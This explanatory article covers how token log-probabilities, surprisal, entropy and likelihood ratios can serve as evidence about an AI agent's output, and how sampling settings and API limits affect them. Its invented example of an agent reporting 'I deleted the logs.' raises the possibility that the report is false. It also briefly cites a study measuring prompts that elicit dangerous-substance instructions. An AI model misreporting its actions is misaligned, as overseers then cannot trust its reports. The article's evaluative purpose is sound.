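# Token log-probabilities as evidence about an AI agent's output: what they measure and where they mislead

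## What is a token log-probability?

A token log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a token, a unit of text, given all the text before it. A value of zero means the model gave the token a probability of 1, and more negative values mean the token was less likely. Anyone with access to these values can add them up for every token in an output to get the log-probability of the whole output, which measures how likely the model was to write exactly that text. This also applies to a model running as an agent, which acts by calling other programs, for example to search the web or edit files.

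The arithmetic is mostly school-level. People go wrong over what the result means, and most of those mistakes start in the mechanics.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Most English words are a single token, often with the preceding space attached. Other languages often need more tokens per word. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

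The program that cuts text into tokens, the tokeniser, usually gets its vocabulary from a procedure named byte-pair encoding. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show it on a toy string, abcababc. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure adds a new symbol, d, to stand for it, and the string becomes dcddc. Now dc is the most frequent pair. A further symbol, e, replaces it, and the string becomes ede. Eight symbols have shrunk to three at the price of a bigger vocabulary. On a large body of internet text the same procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens, and the commonest words end up with one each. (The vocabulary usually allows other ways of cutting the same string, which matters once somebody asks about the string and not about one particular token sequence.)

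For every token in this vocabulary, the network computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows that a token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of that sum. The logarithm of 7.49 is 2.01, so "all" has a log-probability of 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81, and "that" has −2.51.

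Adding 10 to all four scores above leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a logit is neither a probability nor a log-probability. Training determines the probabilities but not the absolute size of the logits. *What does a language model model?*, a blog post, makes this point against a 2026 paper by Minut, Dewidar and Masi. They proposed testing for false statements by taking the logit of a suspicious token, subtracting the logarithm of the softmax sum at the next step, and treating a large drop as a warning. They argued that both terms should measure the probability of the whole text so far. The post replies that nothing in training forces the terms to match. It grants that the test seems to work, perhaps because logits tend to be larger on familiar text, but leaves open whether anyone can make that explanation precise. The dispute doesn't affect log-probabilities, because a constant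 added to every logit cancels in the softmax.

To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, runs the network again, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. Two common settings, temperature and top-p, change the probabilities before each draw, so a token's raw probability can differ from the probability with which it was drawn.

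### From one token to a whole output

The chain rule of probability links the single token to the full text. The probability of a sequence equals the probability of everything but its last token, times the probability of the last token given everything before it. Apply the same split to the shorter sequence, and again, until no tokens remain:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | context) = P(*w*₁ | context) × P(*w*₂ | context, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | context, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

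This is an identity. It doesn't assume that tokens are independent of one another, because each factor takes in all the earlier text. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a completion in just this form, with the prompt held fixed and the product running only over the tokens that come after it. Strictly, the network supplies the factors and nothing else. The loop around it, which draws a token and feeds it back, is what creates a distribution over whole texts, and as *What does a language model model?* notes, a different loop around the same network would create a different one. (Some newer systems don't work token by token at all. Baptista and colleagues describe diffusion language models, which produce a whole block of text by gradually removing noise from it, and the product above is not how those models generate.)

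Here is an invented example. An agent has been tidying a server and writes "I deleted the logs." in five tokens:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| deleted | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.54 |
| the | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.27 |
| logs | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| . | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.21 |

The log-probabilities sum to about −1.58, and *e* to the power of −1.58 is about 0.21, so given this context the model would produce these five tokens in roughly one run out of five. The probability of the complete message includes a sixth factor, the probability that the model stops there instead of going on to "I deleted the logs. Then I restarted the service." With a stopping probability of 0.9, the figure falls to about 0.18.

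Multiplying the probabilities works well enough for five tokens but fails for a thousand. If every token in a thousand-token report had a probability of 0.8, which is high, the product would be around 10⁻⁹⁷, and a computer using the common 32-bit format would round that to zero. The sum of the logarithms is −223, which the same format can store. A tiny probability for a long text is also no sign of anything odd. Every factor below one lowers the product, so length alone makes any particular text improbable.

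### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Much of the literature uses surprisal, which is −log P, instead of log-probability. "Deleted" in the invented sentence has a surprisal of 0.51 nats. Surprisal is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The idea comes from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) sets out the modern definitions, in which rarer events have higher surprisal.

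Entropy is the average surprisal to expect at a position before the draw, with each possible token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ P(*w*) log P(*w*)

The entropy for the four-word vocabulary above is 1.21 nats. The maximum for four words is 1.39, which occurs when all four are equally likely. The entropy is the same whichever word is drawn, but the surprisal is 0.81 nats for "all" and 2.51 for "that".

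Tokens with the same log-probability can come from distributions with very different entropies. "The" had a probability of 0.5 in the agent's sentence, so its log-probability was −0.69. The entropy was 0.69 nats if the remaining probability was all on one alternative, such as "all", but about 4.1 nats if it was spread evenly across a thousand. Someone who has kept only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote can't tell these cases apart.

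Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Jurafsky and Martin explain that comparing texts of different lengths requires a per-token measure because longer texts always get smaller probabilities. Perplexity can also be read as an effective number of options. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) gives the example of 2 nats per token, a perplexity of about 7.4, which is as if the model were picking evenly among about seven tokens at each step. The agent's five tokens average 0.32 nats, for a perplexity of 1.37. Because perplexity is based on an average, one startling token in a long, predictable report will barely change it, though that token may be the only one an investigator cares about.

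Some researchers calculate perplexity for each token separately, as one divided by the token's probability, and *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does so deliberately. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 adds 2.3 nats of surprisal, and so does a fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Single-token perplexity rises from 2 to 20 in the first case and from 100 to 1,000 in the second, so very unlikely tokens stand out as spikes. Surprisals, unlike single-token perplexities, can be added along a text, so surprisal (or log-probability, which is the same number with the opposite sign) is more convenient for working out the probability of an exact output.

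### Which tokens belong to the agent

A chatbot's reply is one block of text after a prompt, but an agent's transcript mixes text the model wrote with text from other sources. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run of ReAct, an agent design from 2023, on a question about what else, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. The model writes a thought and then a search command. A search engine runs the command and returns a passage, which the surrounding software pastes into the context. The model writes another thought and another command, gets an error listing similar titles, tries one of those, and finally answers. The network processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, but it did not generate the question or the search results.

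Only the tokens that the model itself produced count towards its output's probability:

log P(output) = the sum, over the model's own tokens, of log P(token | everything before it)

"Everything before it" includes the tool results. They affect the probability of each token the model writes after them, but their own tokens are not included in the sum. The sum therefore measures how likely the model was to write its output given what the tools returned. It doesn't measure how likely the tools were to return those results, which depends on systems such as search engines and file systems.

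The network can also compute probabilities for the tool results, so it is easy to include them in the sum by mistake. In the invented case, suppose the agent had read a 300-token directory listing before writing its sentence, and the listing's tokens had an average log-probability of −1 nat. Summing over the whole transcript would give about −302 instead of the correct −1.58, and nearly all of that total would measure how predictable the listing was.

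*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Its tokens have log-probabilities like any others, and once the text is in the context, the probability of the answer depends on it.

*Prefill* is text that someone else places in the model's turn, which the model then continues as if it had written that text itself. If an operator had prefilled "I deleted", only the last three tokens of the example sentence would be the model's own, and their combined probability would be 0.38.

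### Scoring text that already exists

When generating text, the network can't compute the distribution for token 500 until token 499 exists, so a 500-token message takes 500 steps. Scoring a finished message takes only one pass because all the tokens already exist and, in the usual design, each position depends only on the positions before it. The network can therefore compute the distributions for every position in parallel, and the scorer looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next at each one. Pretraining uses the same method, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. At every position, the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have written itself.

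A model can therefore score text it didn't write. Anyone with the model's weights can feed in a person's email, or the agent's own message with "deleted" changed to "archived", and get a log-probability. They can also score the same transcript under several models, and each model's stage of training affects its score.

A *base model* is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and generated a similar request about gravity.

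*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant or agent by training it further on example responses and with reinforcement learning. This changes the model's weights, so the same sentence in the same context can have quite different log-probabilities before and after post-training.

### Three questions about one sentence

Readers tend to use a number like the 0.21 for "I deleted the logs" to judge how likely the text was, whether what it says is true, and why the model wrote it.

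The 0.21 answers the question about likelihood, for one model in one context.

A token log-probability doesn't measure whether a statement is true. If an agent reports that it deleted the logs, they may still be on the disk, and someone has to look there to find out. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the standard training methods reward predictable, coherent text and cannot enforce correctness. A model's probabilities may still track the truth on some kinds of question, a property known as calibration, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

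Any of several causes could lead the model to the same five probabilities. A tool might have just reported a successful deletion, the system prompt might have asked for a short status line after every step, or post-training might have favoured agents that report finished work.

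## Why are log-probabilities the right measure of how likely an exact output was?

An output's log-probability is an exact value. The program that writes the text draws every token from the model's distribution, so a token's probability is the chance that the program picks it.

A common way to sample a token is to lay the possible tokens end to end along a line of length 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and pick a random point on the line. In the invented message "I deleted the logs.", the token "deleted" had a probability of 0.60, so it took up 60% of the line. The model produces all five tokens of the message only if five random points each land on the right stretch, which happens about 21% of the time. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) defines the output as a fixed function of the prompt and a sequence of pseudo-random numbers,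 so a text's probability is the share of random sequences that lead to it.

The model generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, so the 0.21 for the agent's message can't be wrong in the way a weather forecaster's 21% chance of rain can. The forecaster is making a claim about the atmosphere and may be mistaken about it.

This holds as long as whoever computes the sum uses the same four things that produced the output:

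- the same weights, since further training or compression changes the distribution
- the same context, including the system prompt and every tool result
- the same token sequence, since a string can usually be cut in more than one way
- the same sampling settings, since temperature and top-p change the probabilities before the draw

Mudireddy and colleagues met the last of these conditions in their experiments. At each step, their program kept only the 100 most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, drew a token using the rescaled values, and saved those values. Records of real agents often don't meet all the conditions, and the sum then measures the probability of a different event.

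The log-probabilities are also exact only for the text that was generated. As Mudireddy and colleagues point out, the distributions along one text are a small part of the full distribution over texts. The network computed probabilities for the third token only given the two tokens that the program had already drawn, so the record doesn't show what would have followed any other opening.

### Counting repeats, and asking for an opinion

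The obvious alternative is to run the agent again and again from the same point and count how often the same text comes back. If the text has probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small

The agent's message, including the stop, had a probability of about 0.18, so 16 runs give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an output with a probability of one in a million, the same chance takes about three million runs. Those runs would typically produce the output about three times, too few to tell one in a million from one in two million. Estimating the probability to within about 10% takes around a hundred occurrences, or a hundred million runs.

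Dorman and colleagues ran into this limit with a very small model trained on children's stories. To see how log-probabilities were distributed, they drew 4.2 million completions of 100 tokens each and counted how many fell in each range of log-probability. Many of the ranges at the extremes were still empty, even though producing any completion in a given range is far more likely than producing one exact text.

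Scoring the text takes a single pass through the network, however small the probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to study prompts designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. They could compute the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each prompt, and they described the alternative, repeated sampling, as "naively expensive". They also warned that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in other words. Counting outcomes across repeated samples can address that wider question, because it works for any outcome someone can recognise. It also doesn't require access to log-probabilities.

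If an investigator instead asked the agent how likely it was to write the message, the reply would be another sampled output, drawn in a new context that contains the message and the question. Nothing in this procedure copies the earlier softmax values into the reply. An answer of "about 30%" might be close, but the investigator would have to compare it with the log-probability to find out.

Asking a different model to judge has the same weakness, and using the judge's log-probabilities instead of its verdict doesn't help, because they measure how likely the judge would have been to write the text. Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to score a long text by OpenAI's o1 Pro. The average surprisal was well above the average entropy of Llama's distributions. This shows that the text was unusual for Llama, but not whether it was unusual for o1 Pro.

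### Every long output is improbable

Suppose an agent writes a 500-token report and the entropy is 0.5 nats at each position. A typical report then has a log-probability near −250, or a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. An accuser could truthfully say that the agent had almost no chance of writing this exact report, but the same would be true of nearly any other report it might have written.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, gives a version of this with a roulette wheel. A correct theory of the wheel gives double zero a probability of 1/38 on each spin. Suppose double zero comes up 100 times in 3,800 spins, exactly as often as the theory predicts. The probability of that precise sequence of results is (1/38)¹⁰⁰ × (37/38)³⁷⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰¹. This is extremely improbable, but the sequence's surprisal is 462 nats, exactly what the theory predicts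 for 3,800 spins with an entropy of 0.1217 nats each.

So the total surprisal needs something to be compared with, and the sum of the entropies is the natural choice. The size of the gap then has to be judged against the usual scatter:

*z* = (*S* − Σ*H*ₙ) / √(Σ*V*ₙ)

Here *S* is the total surprisal of the output and *H*ₙ is the entropy at position *n*. *V*ₙ is the variance of the surprisal at that position, a measure of how much the surprisal depends on which token the program happens to draw:

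*V* = Σ P(*w*) (log P(*w*))² − *H*²

For the four-word vocabulary in the earlier example, the entropy is 1.21 and the variance of the surprisal is 0.28. If all four words were equally likely, the variance would be zero, because every draw would have the same surprisal.

For the 500-token report, suppose the variance at each position is 1. The variances sum to 500, so the standard deviation is √500, or about 22.4 nats. A report with a surprisal of 265 nats is well within the ordinary range. One with a surprisal of 320 nats is 70 nats, or 3.1 standard deviations, above expectation and deserves a closer look.

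The calculation needs the entropy and variance at every position, and a record of only the written tokens' log-probabilities can't supply them.

Mudireddy and colleagues prove that as a model generates a longer text, the text's average surprisal per token converges on the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. The proof assumes only that every token that can occur has at least some fixed minimum probability. The tokens don't have to be independent, and the statistics of the text can change from beginning to end. In the texts they generated with GPT-2 and Llama, average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. For an article from *Harper's Magazine*, scored under Llama, it was several standard deviations higher than expected.

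Passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had surprisals several standard deviations below the expected value. Llama had evidently memorised them, as its average entropy in the *Alice* passage was only 0.11 bits per token. A surprisal far below expectation can therefore be as informative as one far above it. However, these demonstrations covered only a handful of texts, and the theorem doesn't rule out that a text within the normal range came from somewhere else.

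### Why the variances add, and when to distrust the result

Adding variances is usually safe only for independent quantities, and tokens are not independent. For example, "logs" is much more likely after "I deleted the" than after most other phrases.

The test uses each token's departure from its own expectation, which is its surprisal minus the entropy at that position. The entropy already accounts for all the earlier tokens, so the next departure averages zero whatever those tokens were. The departures are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens depend on one another, and their variances can be summed.

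This argument gives a variance averaged over all the texts the model might have written, but an investigator has only the variances along one of them. Mudireddy and colleagues connect the two informally. They imagine a simpler model that draws each token independently from the distributions along that text, and they argue that it gives the same probabilities as the real model for events on that path. This is the weakest step, since the real model's later distributions depend on its earlier draws.

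Mudireddy and colleagues also leave a central limit theorem to future work, and without one, *z* may not follow a bell curve. If it did, about one output in 517 would fall 3.1 or more standard deviations from the mean in either direction. The bound they do offer, Chebyshev's inequality, guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/*z*², or about one in ten.

Dorman and colleagues found that the total log-probabilities of 100-token completions from one tiny model had a "strongly non-Gaussian" distribution, with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. They attribute this to the dependence between successive tokens. They used raw totals, without subtracting the entropies, so their result isn't about *z* itself. But it would be rash to assume that the distribution for an agent's transcripts is closer to Gaussian.

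In practice, one can have the model write a few thousand outputs in the same context, compute *z* for each, and count how many exceed 3.1. Counting works well because such scores are uncommon but not extremely rare.

That frequency applies to a test the investigator picked in advance. If they read the transcript first and then test its strangest paragraph, a high *z* is much weaker evidence, because any long text has a strangest paragraph. Searching a large archive has the same problem. Even if scores follow a bell curve, about one ordinary output in a thousand scores above 3.1, so 10,000 ordinary transcripts should include about ten that do.

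Like perplexity, *z* can fail to reflect a single very unlikely token. If the agent's decision to delete the logs depended on one token with a probability of 0.001, that token's surprisal of 6.9 nats would be less than a third of a standard deviation of the total surprisal for a 500-token report. Assessing that decision therefore requires checking the token's own probability.

### The most probable text is usually a strange one

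It is nearly always a mistake to compare the probability of the actual report, say 10⁻¹⁰⁹, with that of the most probable report the agent could have written.

A toy model in the appendix to Mudireddy and colleagues shows why the most probable text can be atypical. The model has two tokens and repeats the previous one with a probability of, say, 0.9. If it writes 100 tokens, the most probable text is the same token 100 times, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A typical text switches tokens about ten times. Any particular text with ten switches is about 3.5 billion times less probable than the one with none, but there are 17 trillion such texts, and together they account for 13% of all outputs. The most probable text has a surprisal of 10.5 nats, compared with an expected 32.5, so it is 3.3 standard deviations more predictable than average.

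Machine translation researchers met this problem in real systems. For years, translation programs looked for a good translation by trying to find the most probable one. There are too many candidates to check them all, so the programs used beam search, which keeps only a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Each added token lowers a text's log-probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once its total falls below that of the best complete translation found so far.

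In a test on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of them, and these misses kept its output usable. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1.

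The probability of an empty output is just the probability that the model stops at once. If that is one in ten thousand, the empty report will turn up only about once in ten thousand runs, but it is still about 10¹⁰⁵ times more probable than the typical 500-token report above.

Stahlberg and Byrne took their result as evidence of a serious fault in the models. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that a perfectly trained model could behave the same way. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Nearly all the probability is then spread across the 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, while the remainder is split among only ten bad outputs. A model that matches the training data exactly will have a bad output as its most probable text unless the share of bad examples is below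 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If there were only 20 good abstracts, that share could be as high as a third before a bad output became the most probable.

Their experiments fit that explanation. Across 1,000 prompts, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% with LLaMA-7B, a base model, but for 16% and 7.7% with two versions further trained on instructions and conversations. When the base model's most probable output wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. The models are small and old by now, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on size. The most probable output is likely to be sensible when a prompt has few good answers and junk when it has very many.

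This means that "the model's top choice was vastly more probable than what it wrote" is true of almost every ordinary report an agent writes. A highly probable output can also be a bad one. One completion that Dorman and colleagues collected is mostly the syllable "ru" repeated, and the model gave completions like it high log-probabilities because each repetition makes the next more likely.

### What an average per token hides

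Length normalisation divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens, as perplexity does. This is reasonable for comparing two models on the same text, but it is a poor measure of how likely an output was, because outputs of different lengths can have the same average and very different total probabilities.

Length normalisation divides an output's log-probability by its number of tokens, and the resulting average isn't the log-probability of any event. A ten-token reply and a 500-token report can both average −0.5 nats per token, yet the model would write that exact reply about once in 150 runs and that exact report about once in 10¹⁰⁹. Stahlberg and Byrne object that length normalisation has no justification in probability theory. When they used exact search to find the translations with the highest average, the lengths were about right, but the BLEU score was still slightly lower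 than with plain beam search. Yoshida and colleagues add that length normalisation can't catch faults unrelated to length. For example, a translation program that copies its input produces text of about the right length, so dividing by length doesn't penalise the copy.

The average also conceals how much evidence there is. Suppose again that the expected surprisal is 0.5 nats per token with a variance of 1, and that three outputs all come in at 0.64:

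| Length in tokens | Total surprisal | Expected | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 25 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 320 | 250 | 22.4 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 3,200 | 2,500 | 70.7 | 9.9 |

The first row is unremarkable and the last would be very hard to attribute to chance, but a dashboard of averages would show the same number for all three. The average also doesn't show whether the extra 70 nats in the middle row were spread thinly across the whole report or came from ten tokens with 7 extra nats each. In the second case, an investigator would have ten specific places in the report to check.

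Averages are also hard to compare across different kinds of text, because an average of 0.3 nats might be high for routine computer code and low for a story. Subtracting the entropy at each position corrects for this difference, unlike dividing by the length.

### A low probability needs a rival hypothesis

A *z* of 3.1 doesn't by itself show that something other than the recorded model, context and settings produced the report. Sober explains why improbability alone doesn't support that kind of conclusion.

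A hypothesis isn't probably false just because an event it made very improbable has happened. Sober gives the example of drawing the seven of hearts from a shuffled deck. The chance is 1 in 52 if the deck is normal, but someone who draws that card has no reason to think the deck is abnormal. People often assume that the inference is valid as a weaker, probabilistic version of modus tollens, the deductive argument that a hypothesis is false if it implies that something will happen and that thing doesn't happen.

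Even a probability cut-off far smaller than 1 in 52 would not work for language models. Sober discusses a proposal by the biologist Richard Dawkins to reject any theory on which life had less than one chance in 100 billion billion of arising on Earth, a figure based on the number of planets in the universe. Sober rejects the argument. At half a nat per token, the probability of an ordinary language model output falls below Dawkins's cut-off after about 92 tokens.

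An improbable event need not count even somewhat against a hypothesis, Sober argues, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone draws a white ball from an urn, and the hypothesis is that 2% of the balls in that urn are white. If the only other urn it could have been contains 0.0001% white balls, the draw is strong evidence for the hypothesis. Its probability is only 0.02 under the hypothesis, but that is 20,000 times higher than its probability from the other urn.

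The principle at work is the law of likelihood. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave it that name in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (2016), a reissue of his book of 1965, and Sober states it this way:

Evidence *E* favours hypothesis *H*₁ over hypothesis *H*₂ if and only if P(*E* | *H*₁) > P(*E* | *H*₂).

The likelihood ratio is the quotient of the two probabilities, and its logarithm is the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the 500-token report has a log-probability of −250 under one hypothesis and −262 under another, the evidence favours the first by a factor of *e*¹², or about 163,000, even though both probabilities are extremely small.

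Coin tossing shows how much the evidence against a hypothesis depends on the alternative. If a coin is fair, every exact sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same probability, (½)¹⁰⁰⁰, and Sober notes that it would be wrong to count each of them as evidence against fairness. Comparing surprisal with entropy doesn't help here, because every sequence, including a thousand heads in a row, has a surprisal of 693 nats, exactly the expected value for a fair coin. A thousand heads looks like strong evidence against fairness only because a coin with a strong bias towards heads is an obvious alternative. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time makes that sequence roughly 10²⁹⁷ times more probable.

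On this view, a high *z* is a reason to look for other explanations, such as that someone edited the report or that the agent ran at a higher temperature than the log shows. Once an explanation is specific enough, we can calculate the report's log-probability under it, and the difference from the original figure measures how far the evidence favours one explanation over the other. Only a probability of exactly zero rules out the original explanation without such a comparison. If the settings kept only the 100 most probable tokens and the report contains a token ranked 101st, the recorded settings can't have produced it, provided that the recomputed ranking is accurate.

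Not everyone accepts the law of likelihood. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, a 2014 post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, argues that knowing one hypothesis does worse than another doesn't tell us whether there is evidence for or against either, since both may be terrible. For example, an agent's report might be a million times more probable under one guess about the system prompt than under another, even though both guesses are wrong.

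A hypothesis made up to fit the report can also win any such comparison. The hypothesis "the model was bound to write exactly this report" gives the report a probability of 1, so it beats the honest hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁰⁹. The law does imply that the report favours this hypothesis, but Sober adds that the law doesn't settle which hypothesis to believe, or even which is more probable. That also depends on how plausible each one was beforehand. Someone who made up this hypothesis after reading the report could have made up a matching one for any other text, and had no reason in advance to pick this text. Making up the hypothesis afterwards is the same error as choosing the test after seeing the transcript.

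Hacking himself later doubted that a given ratio represents the same strength of evidence wherever it occurs. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) agrees that this is a problem but argues that the ratio can be calibrated. Until someone calibrates it for language models, it is safer to read the 163,000 as a comparison between two particular hypotheses than as a score on a universal scale.

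Likelihoodism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes it, applies only where the likelihoods are completely objective. In much of science that is a severe restriction, because people disagree about how probable a theory makes the data. Language models suit likelihoodism in one respect, because two people who agree on the weights, context, tokens and settings can both compute the likelihood. But a hypothesis such as "the agent wanted to hide its mistake" gives no probability to any sentence until someone specifies a model and a context in which it would be true.

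## Is the recorded number the probability the token was drawn with?

The recorded number is often not the probability the token was drawn with. The program that runs a language model usually adjusts the network's probabilities before drawing a token, and many programs log the unadjusted ones. Rounding errors also make the same weights give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, or on the same hardware when it is handling more requests.

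### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

Temperature, *T*, is a number by which the program divides every logit before applying the softmax:

P_T(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Dividing the logits by the temperature *T* is the same as raising each raw probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, or about 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling.

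At a temperature of 0.5, the less likely of those two tokens has a raw log-probability of −1.61, but the program drew it with a log-probability of −2.83. If a 500-token report had the same 0.8/0.2 split at every position, the raw entropies would sum to 250 nats, but a typical report drawn at that temperature would have a raw surprisal of only 152 nats. That is 7.9 standard deviations below the expected value, and an investigator who didn't know the temperature might conclude that the model had memorised the text.

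Converting a raw log-probability to its value at another temperature requires the whole distribution, because the rescaling depends on every token's probability. If the log contains only the written tokens' log-probabilities, someone has to score the text again.

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest, and rescales. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Greedy decoding, which is what programs do at a temperature of zero, always takes the most probable token. Here is what these settings do to an invented set of continuations after the agent has written "I":

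| Token | Raw | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deleted | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1 |
| archived | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0 |
| moved | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 |
| kept | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Under top-p, "kept" still has a raw log-probability of −3.0, which looks merely unusual, but the program could not have drawn it.

Rescaling has a smaller effect on the tokens that survive top-p. Together they held at least a share *p* of the probability, so each log-probability rises by at most −ln *p*. For a top-p of 0.95, that limit is about 0.05 nats per token, or 26 nats over 500 tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a report on software faults affecting its Claude models, gives typical thresholds of 0.99 or 0.999, which would limit the increase over 500 tokens to about 5 or 0.5 nats.

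The distribution also depends on the order in which temperature and top-p are applied. In the table's example, applying top-p to the raw probabilities keeps three tokens. Applying a temperature of 0.5 first gives "deleted" and "archived" a combined 97% of the probability, so top-p then discards "moved" as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one sampling procedure that filters first and another that applies the temperature first. A log that lists "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9" doesn't fully specify the distribution, because it leaves out the order.

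The gap is largest under greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top token. If every token in "I deleted the logs." was the top choice, the raw probability of the five tokens is still 0.21, but a greedy program would write them every time. Likewise, a thousand-token report could have a raw log-probability of −200 and a true one of zero.

In these cases, the raw value can still be useful for comparing models or contexts, because it gives the probability that the model would write the text at a temperature of 1 with no filters. But it doesn't measure how often the agent would produce the text under the sampling settings actually used.

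### Raw and processed values

Engineers call the values before these adjustments raw log-probabilities and those after them processed log-probabilities. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, can report either. Its V1 engine computes log-probabilities from the raw logits, before temperature, top-k or top-p, according to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on the project's forum. A proposed code change makes an optional mode, `processed_logprobs`, return the values after all three steps, because reinforcement learning may need them.

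This matters in reinforcement learning because one program draws the responses and another updates the weights, and the update assumes that both use the same probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists how probabilities are reported as a separate source of error, alongside numerical differences, outdated weights and splitting the finished text into different tokens. It recommends reporting probabilities from the distribution the token was drawn from. Li, Zhou and Lan sampled at a temperature of 1 with no filters in their experiments, which makes the raw and processed values the same. An investigator who can choose the settings can do the same.

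The record itself can be misread. vLLM returns a cumulative log-probability for each output, but a reader has to find out which kind of value was summed. It can also list which version of the weights produced each stretch of tokens, since a training system may replace the weights partway through a response. In vLLM's format for chat responses, the log-probability field defaults to −9999.0, a placeholder that a script summing the column will treat as the value for an extremely unlikely token.

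### Which services return log-probabilities

People who use a model through a company's API can see only the log-probabilities the API returns. OpenAI's API often returns none for its recent models. These restrictions apply mostly to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but that the list of log-probabilities was empty when the answer also had to fit a fixed data format. Another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error users can expect from GPT-5 models more generally: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

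Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no "none". EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, lists temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as parameters that Astra rejects. CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要* says that OpenAI advises developers to remove those parameters from their requests. The EvoLink and CometAPI accounts agree, but they are second-hand and predate the GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's November 2026 list of changes.

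Outsiders may be unable to get log-probabilities for the most capable agents. The same model may also return them in one configuration and an empty list in another, so it isn't safe to generalise from one request to the next.

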